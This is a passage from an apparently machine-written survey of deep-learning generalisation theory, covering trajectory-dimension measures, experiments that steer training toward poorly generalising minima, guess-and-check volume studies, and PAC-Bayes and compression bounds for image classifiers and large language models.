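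They then fixed the batch size and controlled for the learning rate. On house prices and MNIST, this left no statistically significant correlation between the ordinary dimension and the gap in about two thirds of the 24 cases. The loss-based dimension remained significantly correlated with the gap more often, but in 7 of the 12 house-price cases the correlation was negative, so a higher dimension went with a smaller gap. A more general test for any remaining relation between dimension and gap found none in 20 of 24 cases on MNIST, but found one in most cases on house prices.

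Varying the number of training examples is another useful check, since more data usually makes the gap smaller and a good measure should fall with it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues found that, for a residual network on CIFAR images, the persistent homology dimension rose with the size of the training set and the tail-index measure stayed around 1, while their own estimate of the dimension fell.

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, propose a measure called the sharpness dimension for training with large steps, which may never settle at one point. If the loss along some direction is ½hx², a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. When the curvature h is above 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step. In a real network, however, the parameters can move chaotically while staying within a bounded region. The sharpness dimension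 compares the directions in which a step stretches small differences in the parameters with those in which it shrinks them.

To calculate the dimension, one sorts the logarithms of the stretching factors from largest to smallest and adds them until the next one would make the sum negative. If the logarithms are 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6, the first two sum to 0.3, and the third would take the sum below zero. The dimension is then 2 + 0.3/0.6 = 2.5. The bound again contains the total mutual information, although another version uses path stability instead. The theory guarantees only that the dimension is smaller than the number of parameters. For a network with 12,960 parameters trained on MNIST's 60,000 images, a dimension of 12,000 would satisfy this guarantee and still make the bound vacuous.

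On a network of that size, trained with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the persistent homology dimensions failed to track the gap and the spanning-tree measures were only weakly correlated with it. The sharpness dimension did best, which is notable because two of the four researchers had helped develop the older measures. On a network with 278,800 parameters the results were closer, and one version of the persistent homology dimension had a slight lead when the researchers varied learning rate and batch size separately. They also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on a small collection of Wikipedia text. There, the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the gap across three optimisers.

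Changing the architecture or the starting point is a harder test than changing the learning rate. When Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, neither version of the persistent homology dimension followed the generalisation gap. They also trained some networks on the true labels from parameters that already fitted random labels, and these generalised worse than networks with an ordinary random start. On AlexNet, both versions of the dimension were higher for the networks that generalised worse, as the theory suggests, but on a smaller convolutional network and the five-layer MNIST network both were lower.

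These failures don't contradict the theorems, since a bound can rise even as its complexity term falls, if its dependence term grows enough. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues suggest that the dependence term may dominate in some of their experiments. If so, the dimension of the path measures the complexity term, which contributes less to the bound there.

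## Experiments that mislead gradient descent or remove it

The argument for covering only the parameter settings that training reaches assumes that gradient descent avoids settings that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Researchers have tested this assumption by steering gradient descent towards such settings, and by replacing it with random guesses at the parameters, keeping those that fit the data. If the guessed networks generalise as well as the trained ones, most settings that fit the data must generalise well, and a theory can ignore how training chooses among them. If they generalise worse, the theory has to account for that choice.

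### Starting from weights that fit random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained image classifiers in two stages. They first made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label, and trained the network to fit them all. They then continued training from the resulting parameters, using the original images with the correct labels.

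Plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy in the second stage about as quickly as from an ordinary random start. But on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network got only 56.0% of test images right, compared with 84.8% from an ordinary start. Across four architectures and four datasets, the bad start lowered test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

SGD stayed close to the bad start. In the second stage, the residual network's parameters moved by only 0.21 times the length of the final parameter vector, compared with 0.95 times from an ordinary start. Evidently, a network that fits the correct labels lies near one that has memorised random labels, and SGD barely moves once the training loss is close to zero.

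The usual additions to SGD changed the outcome. Liu and colleagues tested weight decay, data augmentation and momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. The table shows test accuracy for the same network on CIFAR-10.

| Added to plain SGD | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
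| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With all three, the parameters moved a distance 12.4 times the length of the final parameter vector. By the triangle inequality, the starting vector was at least 11 times as long as the final one. The escape therefore consisted largely of shrinking the weights that had memorised the random labels.

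Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, which penalises complicated models directly, contributes far more to generalisation than researchers had thought. The momentum row complicates this, because momentum repaired nearly all the damage without any penalty. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) found another repair that needs no explicit penalty. Its experiment began from a similar bad start, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD can't leave such a point, because both its gradient and its noise vanish there. Randomly changing some labels during training restored the noise, and test accuracy rose to within 1% of the level SGD reaches from an ordinary start.

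If we treat the two stages as a single training method, its typical output on CIFAR-10 has zero training error and a population risk of about 0.44. Even a one-sided bound over the parameter settings this method reaches must therefore be at least about 0.44. So a useful restriction has to specify the starting point and the additions to SGD, as well as the data source.

### How much space the bad solutions occupy

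Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced bad solutions more directly. They added a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of examples from the same source as the training data. Minimising the combined loss gives a network that fits its training data but generalises poorly.

Huang and colleagues applied this to SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers with 531,000 extra images to use as poison. Two residual networks with the same architecture, settings and initial weights both reached 100% training accuracy, but the ordinary one classified 97.1% of the test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%. On a small two-dimensional problem, they also started the poisoned training from points along an ordinary SGD path and found a bad solution close to each one, so SGD passed near bad solutions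 throughout training but didn't end at them.

Their explanation is that good solutions take up more space. They defined the basin of a solution as the nearby region where the training loss stays below some cutoff. To estimate its volume, they moved away from the solution in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r to the edge of the basin in each. In n dimensions the volume is then

volume of the unit ball × average of rⁿ

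On SVHN, the basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of bad ones. A modest difference in width is enough to produce this gap. In a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of the residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

The same arithmetic makes the estimate fragile. With that many parameters, a direction in which the basin extends 1% further contributes about 10^1,165 times as much to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the longest of the 3,000 distances. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) lists this problem and two others. The method counts only points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the basin. The estimate may also change when two consecutive layers are rescaled in opposite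 directions, even though the network's function stays the same. Such rescaling can continue without limit, so the true volume may be infinite. The paper credits *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) with avoiding the infinity by measuring volume under the distribution of initial parameters.

Despite these flaws, Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mixing in wrongly labelled examples amounting to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the basins noticeably smaller. They argue that the differences are too large for errors in the estimates to matter.

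But they also found that the solutions that generalise best can have small basins. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them. When basins are measured by the loss on those 600 images alone, this network has a smaller basin than one trained on only the 600, but it generalises far better. Volume can therefore explain why training on 600 images doesn't produce a poisoned network, and why it doesn't produce one as good as training on all 60,000 would. But volume isn't a general measure of quality, because here the network with the larger basin generalises worse.

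On modular arithmetic and a small two-dimensional problem, training on a smaller dataset found solutions with smaller basins than training on larger datasets did. Fan and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute an explanation based on volume, because many small basins can together take up more space than one large one. Measuring the volumes of a few basins therefore can't show whether that explanation is correct.

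### Guess and Check

A method called Guess and Check samples solutions by repeatedly drawing all of a network's parameters at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, until the network fits the training data.

Suppose that a single draw fits the data with probability p. Let A be a collection of fitting networks, such as those with a test error below 10%, and let P(A) be the probability that a single draw lands in A. The method stops at a network in A on the first draw with probability P(A), on the second with probability (1 − p)·P(A), and so on. The total is

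P(A)·(1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = P(A)/p

This is the prior probability of A given that the network fits the data, so Guess and Check is equivalent to a single draw from the prior restricted to networks that fit. If the prior is uniform over a box of parameter settings, this probability is also A's share of the volume of fitting settings in the box.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), used Guess and Check to test what they called the volume hypothesis: among parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise fill far more of the space than those that do not. If this is true, the method should generalise well without using gradients.

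The method needs 1/p draws on average, so it works only for tiny training sets. A classifier that guesses by coin flip would fit 32 yes/no labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Chiang and colleagues therefore used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and tested on 10,000 examples. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew each parameter uniformly between −1 and 1. The network was flexible enough to fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test examples wrong.

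The guessed networks performed much like those trained with SGD, and better than linear models. Wider networks did better. However, Chiang and colleagues matched the guessed networks to the SGD-trained ones by training loss, after dividing each layer's weights by their norm. In slides about the paper, they acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss even though they classify every training image correctly.

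They also tried larger training sets and more classes, using two gradient-free search methods that improve a network by making small random changes or changing one parameter at a time. These networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. This shows that gradients aren't essential, but, as noted in the slides, it doesn't test the volume hypothesis, because a step-by-step search can have its own bias.

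### Two flaws in the comparison

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similar performance of SGD and guessing to the initial weights Chiang and colleagues used for SGD. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for such a network, so its outputs are large. As soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is almost zero and the gradients are tiny. SGD then practically stops, while the decision boundary is still close to some training images.

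The scale of the weights makes no difference to Guess and Check. Multiplying a layer of Peleg and Hein's ReLU network by a positive number multiplies the outputs but never changes which class has the higher score. They could therefore correct the scale for SGD without affecting the guessed networks. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original scale, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With standard initial weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, so the guessed networks made nearly five times as many errors.

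Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already classified every training image correctly. The smooth loss was still above zero, so SGD kept changing the weights, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. They conclude that solutions as good as SGD's occupy only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the training data.

The other flaw is that networks of different widths are not comparable even when their normalised loss is the same. Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss by the product of the layers' norms, which can grow with width even when the network's function is no steeper. Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the input changes. At a fixed value of this new loss, wider guessed networks did worse, the opposite of the original finding.

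To avoid relying on either version, they based their main comparison on average test accuracy over all fitting networks. They used LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, with up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images. Widening the networks improved accuracy under SGD in every case. It left the accuracy of guessed networks about the same, apart from a slight early improvement for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and didn't change the probability of guessing a fitting network. With more layers, guessed networks did worse, and SGD-trained networks did worse or stayed the same.

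So even in these tests, the volume hypothesis is partly right. An accuracy of 82.8% from 16 images, reached without an optimiser, is far above the 50% expected by chance. A theory based on volume could explain this, and perhaps also the harm done by depth. But the typical solution doesn't improve with width, so explaining why wider networks generalise better after SGD requires a theory of which solutions SGD reaches.

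### Larger training sets

Other researchers found stronger support for the hypothesis by estimating volumes without relying on random guesses to fit the data. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reported that the typical fitting state of a small network was much more accurate on test data than a normally trained network, and that depth was an advantage in that state too. Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang (2026) used simulation techniques from molecular physics on larger training sets. In many of their models, the typical network with a low training loss generalised at least as well as a carefully trained one, although in one case the typical network's advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

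In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that training set size explained the disagreement with Peleg and Hein. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to count the networks with each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves from network to network by flipping a few weights at a time, and it keeps an estimate of how common each combination is. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the higher the estimate, the less likely the algorithm is to move there. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

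The table shows test accuracy for the base network, which has about 76,000 parameters. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image.

| Data | Training images | Random | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
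| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. When there are few examples, the networks that fit them vary widely in test accuracy, and SGD finds unusually good ones. As examples are added, the test accuracies of the networks that fit them concentrate around one value, which moves closer to SGD's accuracy.

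SGD's lead over random networks clearly narrowed from 30 to 300 images, for all three architectures on both datasets. From 300 to 600, it widened slightly in three of the six cases, though these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. The trend also depends on the measure. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this ratio the advantage of gradient training grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

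Six hundred images is also only 1% of the MNIST training set, and networks whose weights can take only two values may behave differently from ordinary ones. Wider random networks usually did better in these experiments, but not in Peleg and Hein's. Depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

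Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simpler problem where they could prove results about guessing. The task is to recover an unknown matrix W\* from n measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements. But W\* has low rank, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows.

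The learner writes its matrix as a product of d weight matrices:

W = W_d · σ(W_{d−1} · σ( … σ(W₁) … ))

The function σ acts on each entry, and is the identity in the simplest case. The depth is d, and the width k is the size of the inner matrices. The width is always large enough to allow a W of any rank, so the architecture doesn't force a low-rank solution. Alexander and colleagues measure generalisation by the average squared error on measurements perpendicular to all those in the training data. The training data alone give no information about these measurements, so a learner can get them right only if it favours some matrices over others.

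They proved that, in the limit of infinite width, Guess and Check is no better on new measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data. For example, when d = 2 and σ is the identity, each entry of W is a sum of k independent random products, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian variable as k grows. The entries also become independent of each other. Because they have equal variance, the components of W along perpendicular directions become independent too, so in the limit, fitting the measurements gives no information about the components of W perpendicular to them.

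The proof holds for any fixed depth and any common prior with independent, symmetric weights, provided that the activation function satisfies σ(−x) = −σ(x), as the identity and tanh do. For Gaussian weights, the probability of good generalisation differs from that of the blind draw by at most order 1/√k.

Gradient descent does well on the same kind of problem. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues for depth two and the identity function. If the initial weights are tiny and the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, gradient descent recovers W\* almost exactly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Training therefore provably reaches a good solution even though the typical solution is provably bad, so a theory based on volume under this prior cannot explain why training succeeds here.

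Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix in a long product stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. If each layer multiplied the ratio of the second-largest stretching factor to the largest by 0.7, for instance, that ratio would be less than a thousandth after 20 layers. A deep product is therefore almost always close to a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of a single row.

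Suppose W\* also has rank one. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two. If the measurements roughly preserve the size of all matrices of rank at most two, a rank-one matrix that agrees with W\* on the measurements must be close to W\*. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a fixed width, the probability of poor generalisation is at most of order 1/d. The prior in this theorem includes an extra step that rescales the whole product to length 1, the length of W\*.

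In their experiments, each repeated eight times, W\* was a 5-by-5 matrix of rank one, and the learner saw 15 measurements, which left ten perpendicular directions undetermined. At depth two, Guess and Check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than the blind draw. At width five, it improved as depth increased and came close to the performance of gradient descent, which did well throughout. The same trends appeared with the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.2 and is not covered by the theory, although gradient descent did less well there. They could not test the ordinary ReLU because it sets so many entries to zero that guessing took too long.

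The depth theorem assumes that the answer is a rank-one matrix, which is the kind that depth makes the prior favour, so it doesn't show in general that deep networks generalise without gradient descent. The width theorem fixes how closely a guess must fit the measurements and then lets the width grow. It doesn't rule out that guessing would work with a much stricter requirement at each width. Both theorems contain unspecified constants and give useful guarantees only for sufficiently large widths or depths.

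The results also don't match Peleg and Hein's experiments exactly. In both, greater width helps gradient descent relative to guessing, but in Peleg and Hein's image classifiers with very few examples, greater depth made guessing worse. A prior that favours simple functions helps only when those functions resemble the true one.

### When a small network explains the data

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved that guessing works for ReLU networks of any depth if a much smaller network could produce the correct outputs. They extended a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues from weights chosen from a finite list of values to weights drawn uniformly from an interval.

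A small network of width w and depth d can be built inside a large one of width W and depth D by keeping the small network's weights, giving every extra unit a strongly negative bias, and keeping the weights from the original units to the extra ones small. The extra units then always output zero, so their outgoing weights can take any value. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights need particular values. The original weights must also have some room to vary, or these copies would have no volume in parameter space. Madhow and Wang show how much those weights can vary without noticeably changing the outputs.

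The copies therefore fill at least a fraction of about q^(−wWD) of the parameter space, where 1/q is roughly the share of its range that each constrained weight may use. Compare this with the bad networks. One with a population risk of at least t fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so on average the bad networks that fit occupy at most that fraction of the space. Dividing one fraction by the other shows that the bad networks' share of the fitting volume is at most about

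q^(wWD) · e^(−tn)

This is tiny once t is well above wWD·ln q/n. For W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, wWD is 100,000, while the network has about 10 million parameters. The guarantee is still weak in practice. This network would need millions of training examples, because the limit that Madhow and Wang prove for ln q grows with the depth of the small network and can easily reach the tens.

The result doesn't contradict the width theorem of Alexander and colleagues, because the bound gets worse as W grows and eventually becomes vacuous if the data stay fixed. The construction also relies on biases and on units that switch off completely, which the factorisations in that theorem don't have.

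Wrong labels weaken the guarantee considerably. Madhow and Wang allow an adversary to change some of the training labels, and their proof adds units to the small network to memorise the changed labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at order Wε over a wide range of sample sizes and eventually rises. With 1% wrong labels and a width W of 1,000, Wε is 10 before any constants, so the bound does not usefully limit an error rate, which can never exceed 1.

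This theorem describes a typical fitting network, but gradient descent found unusually good ones in Peleg and Hein's experiments and unusually bad ones from Liu and colleagues' starting point. The guarantee still holds in weaker form if, for every training set, gradient descent is at most K times as likely as Guess and Check to end in any given set of fitting networks. The probability of a bad outcome then rises by at most a factor of K, which adds (ln K)/n to the risk that the bound allows. With n = 50,000 training examples, even K = e^1000 would add only 0.02, but none of these experiments gives an upper limit on K.

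## Keeping the whole space but weighting it

Madhow and Wang's guarantee leaves the bad networks in the parameter space and relies on them filling little of it. Theorists can do the same with weights other than volume. They give every model a weight before seeing the data, and each model then gets a guarantee that depends on its weight, so nobody has to prove which models training reaches.

### Charging each model for its description

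Let P(h) be the weight of model h, and suppose the weights of all models add up to at most 1. The simplest union bound divides the failure probability δ equally among the models. Here, model h gets the share P(h)·δ instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, its gap reaches t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to P(h)·δ and solving for t gives h its own limit. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

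R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If we give equal weight to each model in a finite set and zero to all others, we get the finite-class bound for that set, so restricting the space is a special case of weighting it.

The length of a computer file is a convenient source of weights. Choose a code that describes each model by a string of bits, such that no model's string is the beginning of another's. If we flip a coin repeatedly, the flips spell out a given string of K bits with probability 2^−K. They can't spell out the strings of two different models, so the weights 2^−K add up to at most 1. A model described in K bits therefore has

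gap ≤ √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With 10 million independent examples, a 100,000-bit description gives a bound of about 0.06, and a 32-million-bit description gives about 1.05. Storing a million-parameter network number by number takes 32 million bits, so the guarantee is useful only if a much shorter file reproduces the network. Marking where an ordinary file ends adds about 2 ln K to K ln 2, which hardly matters for files of this size.

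The class can still contain networks that memorise. There are 2^n ways to give n examples yes/no labels, but fewer than 2^K strings are shorter than K bits, so a network that fits random labels will almost always have a description of about n bits or longer. When the description length K equals n, the bound is about 0.59, and the true gap for a network that has memorised coin-flip labels is about 0.5. The theorem therefore gives a large bound for the memorising network and a small one for a trained network with a short description, whereas a bound based on Rademacher complexity is the same for both.

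This idea is older than deep learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook covers it, along with a version that splits the class into smaller classes and gives each one its own weight and uniform bound. The random-label experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues count against bounds that treat all models alike, but not against these weighted bounds.

### Random choices of models

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same weighting to a random choice of models, Q. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, state McAllester's original version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

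E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

The distance KL(Q‖P) replaces the description length. It is smaller than the average description length because Q does not have to specify one exact model. Suppose that 2^1000 models fit the data equally well and that each has a description of 5,000 bits. Specifying one of them takes 5,000 bits, but if Q picks one uniformly at random, KL(Q‖P) is only 4,000 bits.

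Guess and Check, for example, samples from Q, the prior P restricted to networks that fit the data, so KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a single draw from P fits. With 50,000 examples and p = e^−5000, the sharper form of the bound given earlier limits the average population risk to about 10%. For coin-flip labels, p averages 2^−n over all possible labellings, so the limit is usually about 50% or higher, which is correct because every network has a population risk of 50% on such labels.

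The best prior P, meaning the one that makes KL(Q‖P) smallest on average over training sets, is the distribution of models that the training method outputs across those sets. It covers the reached set and gives more weight to the models that training produces more often. Nobody can compute this distribution for a real network, so researchers use simpler priors, such as a Gaussian or one based on file length.

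### Bounds for image classifiers

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained fully connected networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then added independent Gaussian noise to every weight and used gradient descent to adjust the weights and noise levels to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the initial weights, so the bound's penalty term depended on how far the weights had moved in training.

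The bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The measured error was about 3.2% to 3.5% for the noisy networks and 1.3% to 1.8% for the original networks. Training a network with about 472,000 parameters on random labels raised KL(Q‖P) from about 5,100 to 201,000 and made the bound vacuous, so the method passes the random-label test. However, the theorem bounds only the error of the noisy network, not that of the network with the original weights, even though those weights stayed close to the centre of the noise.

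Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, based the weighting on file length. They deleted most of a network's weights, rounded the rest to a few shared values, and measured the size of the compressed file. Adding noise to the remaining weights saved further bits. For LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, this reduced the effective size to 6.23 kilobytes and gave an upper bound of 46% on the MNIST error. For MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, the effective size was 350 kilobytes and the bound on the ImageNet error was 96.5%. The pruned MobileNet had a measured error of about 40%, and random guessing among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%. Both bounds apply to the compressed network with noise added.

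In the other direction, they proved that if a method overfits, its models must retain information about which examples they were trained on, so on average their descriptions can't be short. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they deleted weights from 56-layer residual networks that had learned different proportions of random labels. Deleting half the weights had almost no effect on training accuracy in any of the networks. After that, accuracy fell faster in the networks that had learned more random labels.

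Lotfi and colleagues made networks far more compressible by training them in a random subspace, as Li, Farkhoor and colleagues had done to measure intrinsic dimension. They also learned which values to round the subspace parameters to, and chose the dimension that best balanced training error against file size. The table shows their bounds on the error rate. For the last column, they used part of the training data to choose the prior and computed the bound on the rest.

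| Data | Prior fixed before any data | Prior chosen with part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The numbers on the right are much better but explain much less. Lotfi and colleagues took the model learned from the first part of the data and tested it on the rest. This gave a guarantee at least as good as earlier bounds with data-dependent priors. Such a bound is close to a measurement on held-out data, and Nagarajan's thesis objects that such a measurement explains nothing.

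The numbers in the middle column don't have this problem, but for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they are only slightly better than chance. The compression depends on structure in the data. Lotfi and colleagues found that networks became less compressible when the pixels or labels were shuffled, and more compressible when training started from a network trained on another dataset.

### The first bounds for language models

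A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so a single confident mistake can make the loss very large. The formulas above require a limit on the loss, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mixed each prediction with a small probability spread evenly over all tokens.

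Tokens in the same document are not independent, so they counted whole documents as examples. Their training set had 9 billion tokens but far fewer documents, so they had to compress the models severely. They let training change each weight matrix only by adding a product of two thin matrices, whose entries they confined to a random subspace.

For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the bound for the compressed model was 12.12 bits per token. Random guessing among the roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62. The compressed model's measured loss on held-out text was 10.53, fairly close to its bound. After ordinary training, the same network had a loss of only 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing. The compressed model also often produced ungrammatical text. The useful bound therefore applies to a much worse model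 than the one whose success needs explaining.

The researchers repeated this for models with up to 849 million parameters. The larger models all had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly better than the smallest model's. They concluded that larger models find more compressible solutions, the opposite of what counting parameters would suggest. The differences are small, though, and the bounds on how often the model's top guess is wrong show no clear trend with size.

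### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use every token as an example. For a model fixed in advance, the difference between the loss on each token and its expected value given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text is. Azuma's inequality can then bound the sum of these differences, as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent ones.

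With so many more examples, the researchers no longer had to change how they trained the models. Instead, they rounded the parameters of ordinary pretrained models. The table gives bounds for GPT-2 on 9 billion tokens and for Meta's LLaMA2, at about 2 bits per parameter, on 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing | Bound on top-guess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
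| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

These bounds cover the rounded models, which still write good text, but the bounds get worse as the models get larger, even though larger models fit the data better. At 2 bits per parameter, the square-root term is about 0.064 for the smallest LLaMA2 model (7 billion parameters) and 0.20 for the largest (70 billion). This term is multiplied by the range of the loss, which is about 15 bits or more, so it adds at least 2 bits more per token to the bound for the largest model than for the smallest.

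The bounds reflect more than simple statistics about which words are common. Lotfi and colleagues also computed them for Markov chains, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones by looking up how often each continuation occurred. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2. Chains that used more preceding tokens did worse because their tables took too many bits to store.

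Unusually, the guarantee limits the expected loss on new next tokens drawn for the contexts already in the dataset. It does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still informative, since many continuations are usually possible and a model can't have memorised them all. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text LLaMA2 was trained on. The bound is valid whether or not the training data included the test text, but the loss on any test text it left out was already a measurement on unseen data.

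### Bounds that shrink as language models grow

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the dataset grows along with the model. For a given amount of computation, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per parameter. The researchers chose checkpoints close to this ratio from Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

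Let C be the description length in natural units (bits times ln 2) divided by the number of tokens. Earlier bounds for tokens grew with √C. Finzi and colleagues proved one whose main term grows with C itself, by taking account of how much the loss varies from token to token. The rounded and smoothed model has an expected loss of at most the original model's training loss plus

C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding)

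where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures the variation in the loss. At 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. With 50,000 possible tokens, C·ln V is then about 1.2 natural units, or nats, while the corresponding term in the older bound is about 2.6. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the whole expression is typically about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11, so the guarantee is far from vacuous. It is still very loose, because language models that see each text only once or a few times have almost no generalisation gap.

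In the experiments, the variation in the loss and the increase in loss from rounding both fell as the models grew. But Finzi and colleagues rounded to 4 bits at every size, so C stayed the same, and the terms C·ln V and √(2C), which make up most of the bound, together stayed at about 2 nats. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because rounding did not work properly on it.

To show that C itself can fall, they measured how much information the model takes in from the data. Their method uses a hypothetical sender and receiver who start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender transmits each token using a code based on the current model, and both then train on that token. By the end, the receiver has the whole dataset and the trained model. The total length of the transmission, minus the length needed to send the same data using the finished model, estimates the information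 in the model. This difference equals the area between the training loss curve and the final loss.

For Pythia, this area grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The information per token therefore falls as models grow. At the sizes tested, this method gave worse bounds than counting rounded parameters, but the trends suggest it would give better ones at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

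Unlike the file-length bounds above, this estimate depends on how training goes. If the loss drops quickly and then levels off, the area is small and the model has a short description. Finzi and colleagues' theory takes the training curve as given, and they acknowledge that this shows that the complexity is low without explaining why.

Some recent bounds apply to the trained network itself, without compressing it or adding noise. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) presents such bounds. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) does too, but its method needs fresh unlabelled inputs.

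### Whether complexity measures predict the gap

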